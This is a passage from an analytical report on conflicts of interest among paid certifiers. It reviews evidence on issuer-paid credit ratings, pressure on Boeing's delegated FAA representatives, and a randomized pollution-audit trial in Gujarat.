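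Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, examined both agencies' switches to issuer pay and concluded that the higher ratings were also better. When the issuer-paid agency was more optimistic about a company than the investor-paid one, the company tended to be more profitable later. After the switches, issuer-paid agencies' default predictions also became more accurate and timely relative to those of investor-paid agencies. Bonsall attributes these results to the additional confidential information an agency gets through a contract with the issuer. An agency that knows little about a company may rate it lower to be safe, then raise the rating once it has seen that information.

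If this is right, S&P's change in 1974 gave investors no reason to worry. This explanation also fits the pattern that Jiang and colleagues found, since confidential information probably matters most for riskier companies, and larger fees can pay for more work. However, an agency can become better at telling strong companies from weak ones and still be too generous to both. Bonsall's results concern how well the ratings predicted outcomes, so they don't rule out that the ratings were both better informed and somewhat inflated.

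A year after S&P's switch, the SEC began designating the agencies whose ratings counted under its rules. Behr, Kisgen and Taillard (2014), in *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?*, used 2,466 observations to compare bonds that Moody's rated by May 1975 with bonds it rated between July 1975 and December 1978. By the end of 1987, 2.18% of the earlier group had defaulted. The default rate in the later group was 4.28 percentage points higher, and most of this difference remained when they compared bonds with the same rating. Bonds that Moody's placed just above the junk boundary after the rule were 19.5 percentage points more likely to fall below it later.

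Moody's had been charging issuers for five years by then, so a change in who paid cannot explain the decline. Behr and colleagues attribute it to regulation, which guaranteed the designated agencies a market whether or not their ratings were good. They also found no deterioration in Moody's ratings during the 11 months between S&P's switch and the SEC rule. This result concerns how Moody's responded to S&P's switch, so it doesn't contradict Jiang and colleagues' finding about S&P's own ratings.

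The earlier group included bonds that had already survived many years since Moody's first rated them. When Behr and colleagues kept only bonds rated or re-rated since December 1971, the difference fell to 2.83 points. This was still large, but the drop suggests that the bonds' age accounted for part of the original gap.

### Agencies paid by investors

Later studies compare the large agencies with small ones that investors pay, such as Egan-Jones. Behr and colleagues cite two, by Beaver, Shakespeare and Soliman (2006) and by Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), that found investor-paid ratings more accurate. Bonsall found the opposite for the 1970s, and that comparison better isolates the effect of who pays because it covers the same firm, S&P, before and after July 1974. Egan-Jones also differs from S&P in its size, methods and access to companies.

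Moody's ratings got worse after 1975, but another study that Behr and colleagues cite found no such decline when Egan-Jones later received the SEC designation. Guaranteed demand may therefore harm ratings mainly when issuers pay, although the two designations came decades apart and Egan-Jones entered a market that the large agencies already dominated.

It may also matter who pays an agency's rivals. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn studied the growth of Fitch, which charges issuers. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, summarizing that study in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013), report that competition from Fitch made Moody's and S&P's corporate ratings higher and less reliable. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang also report Xia's finding that competition from Egan-Jones, which charges investors, improved S&P's ratings, especially of companies that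 outsiders find hard to assess.

Issuers were paying S&P in both cases. An issuer unhappy with S&P could hire Fitch, which gave S&P a reason to be lenient. But an issuer could not stop Egan-Jones from rating it by refusing to pay, and a lower rating from Egan-Jones could embarrass S&P. These incentives could plausibly explain the difference, but Fitch may also have expanded where credit quality was already falling, which would make competition look more harmful than it was.

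Agencies paid by investors can be lenient too. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, finds that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade corporate bonds that offered higher yields. A better rating can reduce the capital that regulated investors must hold against such bonds. Fazeli concludes that rules tied to ratings encourage agencies to inflate their ratings, whoever pays them.

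### Better ratings for valued clients

Other studies test whether agencies favour their more valuable clients. Griffin and colleagues report that He, Qian and Strahan found that larger issuers of mortgage securities received more favourable ratings and that their deals then performed worse. Those deals also sold at higher yields, so buyers had at least partly noticed the extra risk. The result fits the model in which fees outweigh reputation, but large issuers may also have sold different loans from small ones, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they can measure.

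Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that ordinary companies with longer agency relationships had better ratings than similar newer clients. The long-standing clients did not default less often, though they should have if the agency had learned good reasons over time to rate them higher. Their ratings advantage was larger where companies had more reason to pressure the agency or manipulate what they told it. Investors also paid less for the long-standing clients' bonds.

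Bending is one explanation for this. Another is that companies with harsh ratings were more likely to leave, so the clients who stayed were disproportionately those whose ratings were too high. This slow form of rating shopping could happen even if every analyst was honest.

An agency can profit from higher ratings even if it did not raise them for that purpose. *Do Rating Agencies Benefit* covers Moody's and Fitch's recalibration of municipal bond ratings, which gave their clients higher ratings and lower borrowing costs. Both agencies then collected larger fees and gained market share.

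A rating agency's owners, like its clients, may influence its ratings. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together held about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's gave more generous ratings than S&P to companies in which these two shareholders had important investments. The difference increased with the size of the investment and how long it had been held, and the issuer's characteristics did not explain it. If the shareholders' interests did, changing only who pays the fees would not remove the bias.

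### AAA ratings beyond the model

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compares a leading agency's ratings of 916 CDOs with the output of the agency's own model. Griffin and Tang's later work identifies the agency as S&P. The model estimated how much of a CDO's pool could be lost in a scenario so severe that only a AAA tranche had to survive it. If that estimate was 40%, the model supported a AAA rating on the other 60% of the pool.

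Griffin and Tang (2009) report in a draft of their study that the rating agency's model supported AAA ratings for an average of 63.4% of each CDO, but 75.5% was actually rated AAA. Adjustments made outside the model accounted for the difference of 12.1 percentage points, and 84% of them were upward. By 2007 the average adjustment was 18.2 points.

S&P made the largest additions to CDOs for which its model supported the smallest AAA share. In the lowest fifth, the model supported an AAA share of 42.6% and S&P added another 26.8 percentage points. In the highest fifth, S&P added essentially nothing. Rating agencies say they also consider whether a CDO has an experienced manager, insurance or a cash reserve, any of which could justify an upward adjustment. Griffin and Tang found that these three factors explained less than an additional 1% of the variation.

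The CDOs that received the largest adjustments suffered more severe downgrades through July 2009 than the rest, which should not have happened if the adjustments had reflected good information that the model lacked. With Griffin and Tang's fullest set of controls, an adjustment of average size was associated with about 26% higher odds of a worse downgrade. The effect is meaningful but not enormous, and it could partly reflect the risky collateral that had led the model to support so little AAA. Griffin and Tang acknowledge that they cannot rule out an omitted factor closely related to the model's output.

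Griffin and Tang also checked the default standard that S&P fed into the model. Before April 2007, 91.2% of AAA-rated CDOs met only S&P's AA standard. From about April 1, new CDOs generally met the published AAA standard, while older ones stayed on the looser one. Griffin and Tang searched for an announcement of the change and found none.

The looser standard added only about 2.7 points of AAA, far less than the adjustments did, and S&P was stricter than its published standard for tranches rated BBB or lower. Still, a bad forecast of house prices would not cause an agency to depart from its published standard. Together, the adjustments and the looser standard left the average AAA tranche with only as much protection as S&P's own criteria required for BBB.

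None of this shows that a client asked for the difference. Griffin and Tang came closer to showing this in a 2011 study, which Griffin and colleagues summarize. The S&P staff who rated new CDOs used more favourable assumptions than the staff who monitored them afterwards. The first group dealt with banks that had not yet closed their deals and could still switch to another agency.

### Catering or shopping

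Shopping and catering both inflate published ratings, but their effects differ when two agencies rate the same security. With shopping, honest agencies disagree and issuers publish only the favourable opinions, so a CDO with two AAA ratings should be safer than one that could obtain only one. Griffin and colleagues tested this on 2,790 CDOs from 1997 to 2007. Investors accepted lower yields on AAA tranches that both Moody's and S&P had rated, as if they trusted the second opinion. But those tranches defaulted more often than tranches rated by only one of the two.

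Most issuers kept both agencies. Both rated 84.7% of the AAA CDO capital that at least one of them rated. They agreed on 96.3% of the capital to which at least one had given AAA.

That agreement is suspicious because the agencies' assumptions differed widely. Griffin and colleagues obtained the inputs each agency used for 716 CDOs. On the same deal, the agencies' estimated default probabilities differed by 30.3% on average and their default correlations by 57.2%. In a common model, these differences would have changed the size of the AAA tranche by 10.5%.

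The agencies narrowed the gap between their results with adjustments. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P adjusted its result upward by about 7%. When S&P's assumptions allowed 10% more than Moody's, Moody's adjusted upward by about 3.5%. The agencies did not discuss their results with each other, but the bank arranging the deal talked to both and could tell one what the other had offered.

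The adjustments predicted later downgrades, and the agency that had originally judged the collateral to be riskier later downgraded the CDO by more. This suggests that its first assessment was better than its published rating, which makes it less likely that agencies were using information outside their models to correct ratings that were too strict. The evidence favours catering over pure shopping, although an agency has no reason to cater unless issuers can shop. However, downgrades are the agencies' own decisions, so they are less independent evidence than the defaults.

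Other studies did find signs of ratings shopping. In *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010), Benmelech and Dlugosz found that asset-backed securities with only one rating suffered more downgrades than those with several, though their data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. Griffin and colleagues also cite evidence of shopping among corporate bonds near the boundary between investment grade and junk, where one favourable rating can be worth the most.

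### How much AAA investors lost

Contrary to the popular account, most AAA subprime bonds did not become nearly worthless. A study by Ospina and Uhlig, quoted in the statistics blog post *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018), found that AAA subprime mortgage securities had lost an average of 0.42% of principal by December 2013. AAA securities backed by prime loans, which went to borrowers with strong credit, had lost 2.2%.

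The likely reason is the cushion beneath the AAA tranches, which averaged 17.6% of a subprime deal, according to New York Fed figures that Coffee cites. Agencies could accept a thinner cushion in prime deals because they expected fewer defaults. This is important evidence for honest error, or even for reasonable accuracy, in the largest part of the market. It also fits the S&P email about delayed corrections to its mortgage model, since that email concerned tranches rated BBB and below.

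A loss of 0.42% was still large for a AAA security, as Ospina and Uhlig accept. For comparison, Fitch's standard for a AAA CDO tranche allowed a 0.08% chance of default over seven years. But one terrible decade cannot disprove an estimate of a rare event. The average may also include much worse results for loans made just before the crash, and government rescues and low interest rates after 2008 probably reduced the final losses.

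The CDOs built from mortgage securities did much worse. Benmelech and Dlugosz report that CDOs of asset-backed securities made up 42% of financial institutions' write-downs worldwide. Griffin and Tang's draft gives figures for each type of CDO, so readers can compare S&P's adjustments with the later downgrades.

| What the CDO held | Average AAA added beyond the model | AAA tranches downgraded by July 2009 |
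|---|---|---|
| Bonds | 10.4 points | 24.0% |
| Loans, mostly to companies | 16.0 points | 30.0% |
| Asset-backed securities, mostly mortgages | 8.1 points | 78.6% |
| Other CDOs | 14.7 points | 63.0% |

The pattern of failures was nearly the reverse of what we would expect if the adjustments had been the main cause of the collapse. In that case, CDOs of corporate loans would have failed most and CDOs of mortgage securities least. The corporate loan figure was still rising in July 2009, because large-scale downgrades of those CDOs had begun only that April, but the gap is too wide for this delay to explain fully. A shared mistake about how mortgages would default together, magnified by slicing the loans twice, fits the table better. Within each type of CDO, larger adjustments still went with worse downgrades, so leniency probably worsened the damage from a bad forecast.

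### The defence of issuer-pays

Defenders of issuer-pays point out that lower-rated securities defaulted more often. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) finds that this held over ten years, even for mortgage securities and CDOs involved in the financial crisis. It concludes that, despite the potential conflict of interest, issuer-pays gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than investor-paid or government-sponsored ratings would.

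The ranking matters to an investor choosing between two bonds, and an agency that sold its grades to the highest bidder could not have preserved it. But ratings can be in the right order and all be too high, which matters to a pension fund that may buy anything above junk. Behr and colleagues found this pattern after 1975. Companies that Moody's rated Baa (its equivalent of BBB) were 3.6 times as likely to default as those it rated A, compared with 3.0 times before the rule, so the order was intact. Yet default rates had risen within almost every grade.

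The case for issuer-pays is strongest for ordinary corporate bonds, because Bonsall's results on accuracy come from that market and the bonds are hard to redesign to suit a rating. Mählmann, like Jiang and colleagues, also found favoritism there, but it was modest. The effect in the 1970s was a fifth of a rating category, whereas Griffin and Tang found a gap between AAA and BBB in CDOs.

### When the subprime fees disappeared

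Lucas found that S&P's subprime ratings were still too high well after April 2008, when it had no new deals to win. That July, analysts at UBS expected 257 of the 480 bonds they tracked to lose all their principal, and all 257 eventually did. At the time of that forecast, S&P still rated 39 of the 257 investment grade. In February 2009, S&P's forecasts of subprime losses were lower than those four banks had published two or three months earlier.

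Responding to the threatened federal lawsuit, Standard & Poor's (2013) disputed the charge that it was slow. It said that between February and July 2007 it had taken 637 negative actions (250 downgrades and 387 warnings of possible downgrades) on subprime securities issued in 2006. But that period includes July, when the mass downgrades began, so the total doesn't show how much S&P had done before then.

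Even without new subprime fees, S&P still had a commercial motive, because the same banks brought it other business and might have withdrawn it in retaliation. Lucas finds this implausible, because many corporate investors required S&P ratings and a bank that boycotted the agency would have served its own clients badly. The banks were also forecasting higher losses than S&P was, which they would have been unlikely to do if they were pressing it to stay optimistic.

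Other motives for moving slowly are harder to dismiss. Downgrades would harm investors who already owned the bonds, and S&P may have worried about helping anyone who sued over its original ratings. Neither motive is evidence that S&P was still giving in to issuers.

Lucas's benchmark also has weaknesses. Lucas worked at UBS, which made the main forecasts, and before and after that at Moody's, S&P's rival. Market prices supported the UBS forecasts for the lower tranches but were less reliable at the top. In April 2008, traders demanded 5% to 42% of face value upfront to insure the AAA bonds in the subprime index, while the eventual loss on all AAA subprime securities averaged 0.42%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the bonds in the index were only the last AAA tranche to be repaid in deals from the worst years. Still, some of S&P's reluctance to cut AAA ratings may have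 been sound judgment.

Fitch's record supports Lucas's view that skill mattered. Lucas found that Fitch's subprime ratings in 2007 and 2008 were more accurate than the other agencies', though still too high. Fitch also depended on issuers, and Lucas accuses it of doing more than any other agency to promote rating shopping. Being paid by issuers therefore cannot by itself explain why S&P was slower to downgrade.

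### Newer agencies and private credit

In 2006 Congress responded to the large agencies' dominance by making it easier for others to obtain the SEC designation, and by 2023 ten agencies had it. Lucas cites a 2019 *Wall Street Journal* analysis of about 30,000 ratings on $3 trillion of debt. In most kinds of structured finance, the challengers DBRS, Kroll and Morningstar were more likely than Moody's, S&P and Fitch to give the higher grade to the same bond. Sometimes one agency rated a security AAA and another rated it junk.

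An issuer has little reason to hire a lesser-known agency unless it expects a better grade, so the published ratings of such agencies would be higher even if their standards were no looser on average. The higher ratings therefore may not reflect the kind of loosening that Becker and Milbourn found when Fitch grew, although the pattern looks similar.

Such comparisons are harder for private credit, meaning loans that investors negotiate directly with borrowers outside the public bond market. Insurers hold some of these loans, and a rating can determine how much capital they need to set aside, so the borrower and the insurer may both want a high grade. If the agency gives the rating only to the parties to the loan, outsiders cannot compare it with a rival agency's the way Jiang and colleagues did for public bonds. An insurance regulator could grade a sample of these loans itself and later check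 both sets of grades against defaults.

State insurance regulators, acting through their national association, removed ratings from insurers' capital calculations for mortgage securities, and by 2023 they were proposing to do the same for other asset-backed securities. Removing ratings from these calculations would weaken insurers' interest in inflated ratings, but making insurers pay for ratings would not, because insurers are among those who benefit when ratings are inflated.

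## Surveys and complaints of pressure on certifiers

Surveys give some idea of how many of Boeing's representatives felt pushed to approve things, which the four cases of silence that House investigators documented on the 737 MAX could not show. The surveys are much weaker evidence of whether the pressure changed what anyone signed.

### Boeing's survey of November 2016

In November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the MAX, Boeing surveyed its certification unit. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, more than 520 members answered, and 39% of the authorized representatives among them believed they had experienced undue pressure. Of those, 80% had experienced it more than once. DeFazio and Larsen, the Democrats who led the House investigation, wrote to colleagues that 29% worried about reporting it. According to the Wall Street Journal, these respondents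 agreed with the wording "concerned about consequences if I report potential undue pressure."

Congress got the survey results from a whistleblower, because Boeing had not included them in the documents it handed over. The respondents worked on a range of airliners (Davis, 2019, *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe*), so the 39% is not a figure for the MAX alone.

Roughly 200 people reported feeling pressured in the survey. Boeing had about 1,500 representatives, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But even if nobody who skipped the survey had felt pressured, 200 would be about 13% of the total, too many to attribute to a few difficult managers.

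In their comments, respondents pointed to heavy workloads, schedules and the "dual role" of representatives who also served as Boeing's technical experts. Heavy workloads are weak evidence that representatives gave in to the company paying them, since the FAA's own engineers were overstretched too. Schedules are stronger evidence, because the delivery dates were Boeing's. The dual role comes directly from letting a manufacturer's employees certify its products. According to the slides presenting the results, "conflict can occur" when people have to develop a technical proposal and then approve it.

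Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the House committee in October 2019 that competitive pressure never took priority over safety, and that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. But respondents could understand how to report pressure and still be afraid to do it. If 97% understood the procedure and 29% feared the consequences of reporting, at least 26% must have done both.

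A Boeing board member made the better argument that an internal review had found no undue pressure that would have compromised safety. This could be true even if all 200 people were right about the pressure, because a representative can be pressured and still refuse to sign. But Boeing conducted the review itself, and the survey figures can neither confirm nor refute its finding.

### Did the pressure ease?

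Boeing surveyed its representatives again in 2019. In 2022 it hired an outside firm, Integrity Lab, which worked with the FAA on the survey questions. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* reports both sets of results.

| | November 2016 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the survey | Boeing | Boeing | Integrity Lab, for Boeing |
| Responses | More than 520 | About 600 of 1,000 | About 710 of 1,000 |
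| Perceived pressure or interference | 39% | 40.1% | 13.9% |
| Feared consequences of reporting it | 29% | 37.1% | 24.1% |

The 2016 and 2019 figures for pressure nearly match, which suggests that the 2016 result was not a fluke. Differences in who chose to answer are unlikely to explain the large fall after 2019. At least 24% of all representatives perceived interference in 2019 (40.1% of the 60% who replied), and at least 10% did in 2022. The true share could have stayed at 24% only if nobody who skipped the 2019 survey had perceived interference and about half of those who skipped the 2022 survey had.

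Different questions could more easily explain the drop from 40.1% to 13.9%. For example, asking about the past year will produce a lower figure than asking about a whole career, even if nothing has changed. Boeing released only a summary of the 2022 results, so outsiders cannot rule this out. Respondents' own views of the trend avoid the problem because they do not require comparing two questionnaires. In 2022, 49.4% thought interference was becoming less of an issue, 5.6% thought it was getting worse, and the rest saw no change. Some improvement therefore seems likely, though probably less than the drop implies.

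Perceived interference fell by about two-thirds, but fear of retaliation fell by only about a third. By 2022, more representatives feared the consequences of reporting interference than had encountered any. This fear may also have affected their survey answers. The questions appear to have let Boeing break down the answers by location and job, so representatives in small teams might reasonably have doubted that they were anonymous.

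Asking government-employed certifiers the same questions would better test whether being on Boeing's payroll matters. The FAA surveyed its own staff about safety culture in 2019–2020, but only 1,814 of 7,147 people (about 25%) answered, so the results are weak evidence about the whole workforce. If 40% of those who answered had reported a problem, the true share among all 7,147 could have been anywhere from 10% to 85%. The error could run in either direction, because angry employees have more reason to answer and frightened ones have more reason not to.

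### What representatives told the expert panel

After the crashes, Congress ordered an independent review of how Boeing managed safety and its delegated work. The FAA published the resulting report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, in February 2024. The expert panel held more than 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with Boeing and FAA employees. It also reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys by Boeing and two unions.

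In 2021 Boeing separated the administration of its certification unit from its design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise representatives. The panel concluded that the restructuring had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide whom Boeing furloughs first. It also found that managers who set pay and promotions might be assigned to investigate safety reports. Representatives were among those who questioned whether Boeing's reporting systems would protect them.

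The panel's interviews are better evidence than a questionnaire, because interviewers can ask what someone means by pressure. They are evidence about whether managers had the opportunity to retaliate, since the panel did not set out to count how often managers had done so. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, and some panel members felt that employees treated the interviews as an audit. If the briefings made people more guarded, the interviews would understate the problem.

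The panel also noticed that experienced engineers had retired or left during the pandemic, and that some representatives outside Washington state felt isolated and had little organized mentoring. Questions about pressure would not reveal these problems, because an inexperienced engineer can miss a flaw without feeling any pressure. Such a mistake is an honest error, unless an FAA office would have kept or trained better people.

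### Thirty-four allegations

Since September 2022 the FAA has required companies with delegated authority to report allegations of interference. Boeing investigates each allegation itself, and the FAA then accepts or rejects its conclusions. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) examines how well this process worked at Boeing.

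Of the 34 allegations Boeing had reported, the FAA had closed 14, after an average of 335 days, and had been reviewing the other 20 for an average of more than 454 days. The 335-day average understates how long reviews take because it leaves out the slowest cases. The average across all 34 allegations was already about 405 days and still rising. The FAA's limit for its internal review was 30 days until September 2023, when it added a second layer of review and extended the limit to 75 days.

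Boeing and the FAA both caused delays. Boeing took nine months to put the new reporting rules into its procedures manual, partly because the FAA didn't enforce them. Before that, Boeing took almost six months on average to tell the FAA about an allegation. Afterwards it took no more than seven days, but it still left out details the FAA needed to judge Boeing's investigations, so the agency had to request them in writing and wait.

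A representative deciding whether to report a manager would have noticed these delays, which made silence more sensible even for someone sure of the facts. If a case takes more than a year, the same manager may write one or two of the representative's performance reviews before the FAA reaches a decision. The delays do not show that any allegation was true, and the auditors did not say how many the FAA upheld.

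Many people who faced interference probably did not make a formal allegation. In the 2022 survey, about 100 people (13.9% of about 710) reported interference, roughly three times the number of formal allegations that the auditors counted two years later. The ratio is only rough because the two figures cover different periods and several respondents may have been describing the same incident.

For the same reason, complaints can rise when conditions improve. Suppose managers interfere 100 times in a year and representatives report 10 of the incidents. If the company halves the interference and representatives come to trust it enough to report 60% of what remains, complaints will triple to 30. Complaints could also fall because people have given up on reporting. The number of complaints is informative only alongside an anonymous survey that repeats the same questions every year. The FAA proposed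 such a survey in draft guidance in 2022.

### Pressure at the end of the line

The FAA managers who oversaw final inspections told the auditors that representatives were most likely to face undue pressure during these inspections, because the airworthiness certificate is the last thing Boeing needs before it can deliver an aircraft. When Boeing's own unit did the inspections, the company could submit an aircraft at any time, which could leave the inspector too little time to do the job properly. The managers gave a judgment rather than a count of incidents, but it fits the explanation that pressure on salaried certifiers depends on deadlines.

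The delivery schedule was straining the factory before the first crash. On June 9, 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the plant that assembled the 737, warned the head of the programme that 38 unfinished aircraft were standing outside and that the workforce was exhausted. Pierson wrote that employees were "either deliberately or unconsciously circumventing established processes", and recommended stopping the production line. Boeing kept increasing production. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the problems Pierson described contributed to either crash. Pierson was not a certifier, but his warning is relevant to surveys of certifiers because people who cut corners unconsciously will not report it.

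In August 2023, FAA managers began the process of letting Boeing's unit issue certificates for the 737 and 787 again, which the agency has since done. Pressure was most likely in the inspections for these certificates, but the managers did not know that colleagues were still investigating allegations of pressure within the unit.

### When representatives refused

A few cases include details of what happened after the pressure. The FAA (2020) proposed penalties of $1.25 million against Boeing over its 787 plant in South Carolina. It alleged that Boeing managers outside the certification unit had pressured or interfered with representatives between September 2018 and May 2019, and again during an inspection in February 2020. Some representatives had also reported to managers whom the FAA had not approved for that role. The FAA found that in both cases the representatives had still fulfilled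 their duty to make sure the aircraft were safe before issuing certificates. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $1.2 million.

This finding is the clearest evidence that pressure need not change a decision. However, the FAA had reason to prefer it, since the opposite finding would have cast doubt on certificates issued in the FAA's name. It is also easier to check whether a finished aircraft matches its approved design than whether an engineer judged a new design too leniently, so the finding is a poor guide to what happened with MCAS.

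The engineers' union at Boeing described a similar refusal over an engineering analysis. According to SPEEA (2024), two representatives insisted that Boeing redo work to comply with new FAA guidance, and they won after nearly six months of argument, with the FAA's backing. The union alleges that Boeing then retaliated in their performance reviews. A union has an interest in making such accusations, but this one matches the weakness that the expert panel had identified two months earlier. If the allegation is true, the pressure failed in this case but may still work on the next engineer, who now knows that refusing can lead to a worse performance review.

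The most serious recent allegation is that a Boeing employee from outside the unit pressed a representative to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the representative had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. The FAA (2025) announced this finding in September 2025, when it proposed fines of $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Most of the violations concerned manufacturing quality, including those connected with the panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024.

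The FAA did not say whether the representative signed. If the representative did, this would be a plain case of bending to pressure, because the representative's own judgment is on record and the reason for overriding it was commercial. The FAA had by then taken over issuing the MAX's final airworthiness certificates, but this had not removed the pressure on Boeing's representatives to approve earlier steps.

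Neither the FAA nor the union said in any of these cases that a representative had given in. This is partly because a representative who gave in would have to admit signing something improper in order to complain, while one who refused has a grievance and nothing to hide. Complaints will therefore make certifiers seem more resistant to pressure than they are. Surveys miss the representatives who share the company's view, since they can truthfully answer that nobody has pressured them.

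## Experiments and trials that changed who did the checking

Unlike a survey, a trial can show whether certifiers' findings would change if the company no longer chose and paid them, because it makes that change for some certifiers and not for others. Researchers ran one in the Indian state of Gujarat with auditors who measure factory pollution.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required an annual environmental audit from plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured the pollution in its air and wastewater, and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe several safeguards: audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than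 three years running, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports.

The regulator, the auditors and the plants nevertheless all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

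The trial ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half at random for a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineering colleges then repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later. In the second year the researchers also paid for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

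Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system without warning the auditors. This let the researchers measure how inaccurate the auditors' readings were under each arrangement.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees, from the plant | 45,000 rupees, from a central pool |
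| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of the same particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "within the limit" readings in audits over repeat checks, all pollutants | 29 points | About 5 points |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat checks found 59% of them above it. Honest measurement errors would have scattered in both directions instead of bunching just below the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

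Some audit firms worked under both systems, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. A lack of skill or equipment can't easily explain the difference, because the firm would have had the same shortcomings at both sets of plants. When Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' readings with the repeat checks, the improvement was somewhat smaller and, with fewer readings, could have been due to chance.

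Most of the false reports disappeared under the new system, so the trial is the clearest evidence we have that certifiers bend their findings to suit the clients who pay them.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical spread between readings). This estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose.

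The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit. More truthful certifiers helped mainly where the regulator was prepared to act on their reports. FAA managers did not always act when their own specialists objected to a Boeing design.

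### Four changes in one package

The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. The new system introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment at a higher fee and repeat checks at the same time, then added pay for accuracy a year later. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately.

The evidence on individual parts of the new system is weaker. Auditors working under it were already reporting more pollution in the first year, before accuracy pay began, so accuracy pay was not necessary for an effect. But the readings they reported fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, just when accuracy pay was introduced. This suggests that accuracy pay helped, although something else may have changed that January.

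The repeat checks probably also improved accuracy. Audit firms that had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at plants under the old system, apparently because they realized that someone might check those readings too. Higher pay alone probably did not make auditors honest, since firms working under both systems had the extra money but still reported less pollution at the plants that hired them directly.

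No separate evidence of this kind exists for the source of the payment. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other in any case. If plants could still choose their auditor, auditors known for leniency would still win business, even if a central pool paid them a fixed fee. If nobody repeated the readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, a randomly assigned auditor would still have reason to make up the numbers.

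This reasoning also applies to the 2008 agreement on upfront rating fees, which still let issuers choose their agency and did not require anyone to repeat its work. The Gujarat results are therefore not evidence that such a narrow reform would succeed, or that pooled funding alone would make AI audits honest.

The researchers raised the pool's money for the study, but a permanent system would need a levy on plants or a public budget, and plants that paid a levy might lobby over how the regulator spent it. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. They warn that the results might fade over time, for example if the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

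Pollution auditors also differ from rating agencies in ways that limit the comparison. The agencies were highly profitable, so their fees were high enough to cover the work. More importantly, a second technician can measure the same chimney ten days later, but nobody can measure the true risk of a AAA bond. A second analyst could review the rating but might share the first one's mistaken forecast. Final inspections of aircraft are closer to the Gujarat case, because a second inspector can examine the same aircraft.

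### Boeing and the FAA in alternating weeks

On September 29, 2025, the FAA (2025) began letting Boeing's certification unit issue airworthiness certificates again for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Boeing's unit and FAA inspectors issued them in alternating weeks. On July 17, 2026, the FAA announced that over the previous eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" whichever side issued the certificates. Boeing took over issuing all of them on July 20.

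Comparing alternating weeks is reasonable because the aircraft came from the same production lines during the same months, so a general decline in workmanship would have affected both sides' findings. If Boeing's unit had been passing aircraft with common and obvious defects, it should have recorded noticeably fewer of those defects than the FAA did. It did not, which is some evidence that the unit was not passing such aircraft.

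It is hard to say how much evidence this provides, because the FAA gave no figures when it announced the decision. It did not report how many aircraft each side had inspected, what counted as a finding, or how close two results had to be to count as comparable. The arrangement had also run for more than nine months, and the FAA did not explain in the announcement which eight of those months it used.

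Sample size matters most for rare defects. Suppose the FAA's inspectors and Boeing's unit each inspect 200 aircraft, 2% of which have a serious fault, and the FAA catches every fault while Boeing's unit catches only half. On average the FAA would find four faults and Boeing's unit two, but by chance Boeing's unit would find at least as many as the FAA about a quarter of the time. A trial of this size would be large enough to reveal a difference in catching common, minor defects, but far too small to show that Boeing's unit was equally good at catching the faults most likely to cause an accident.

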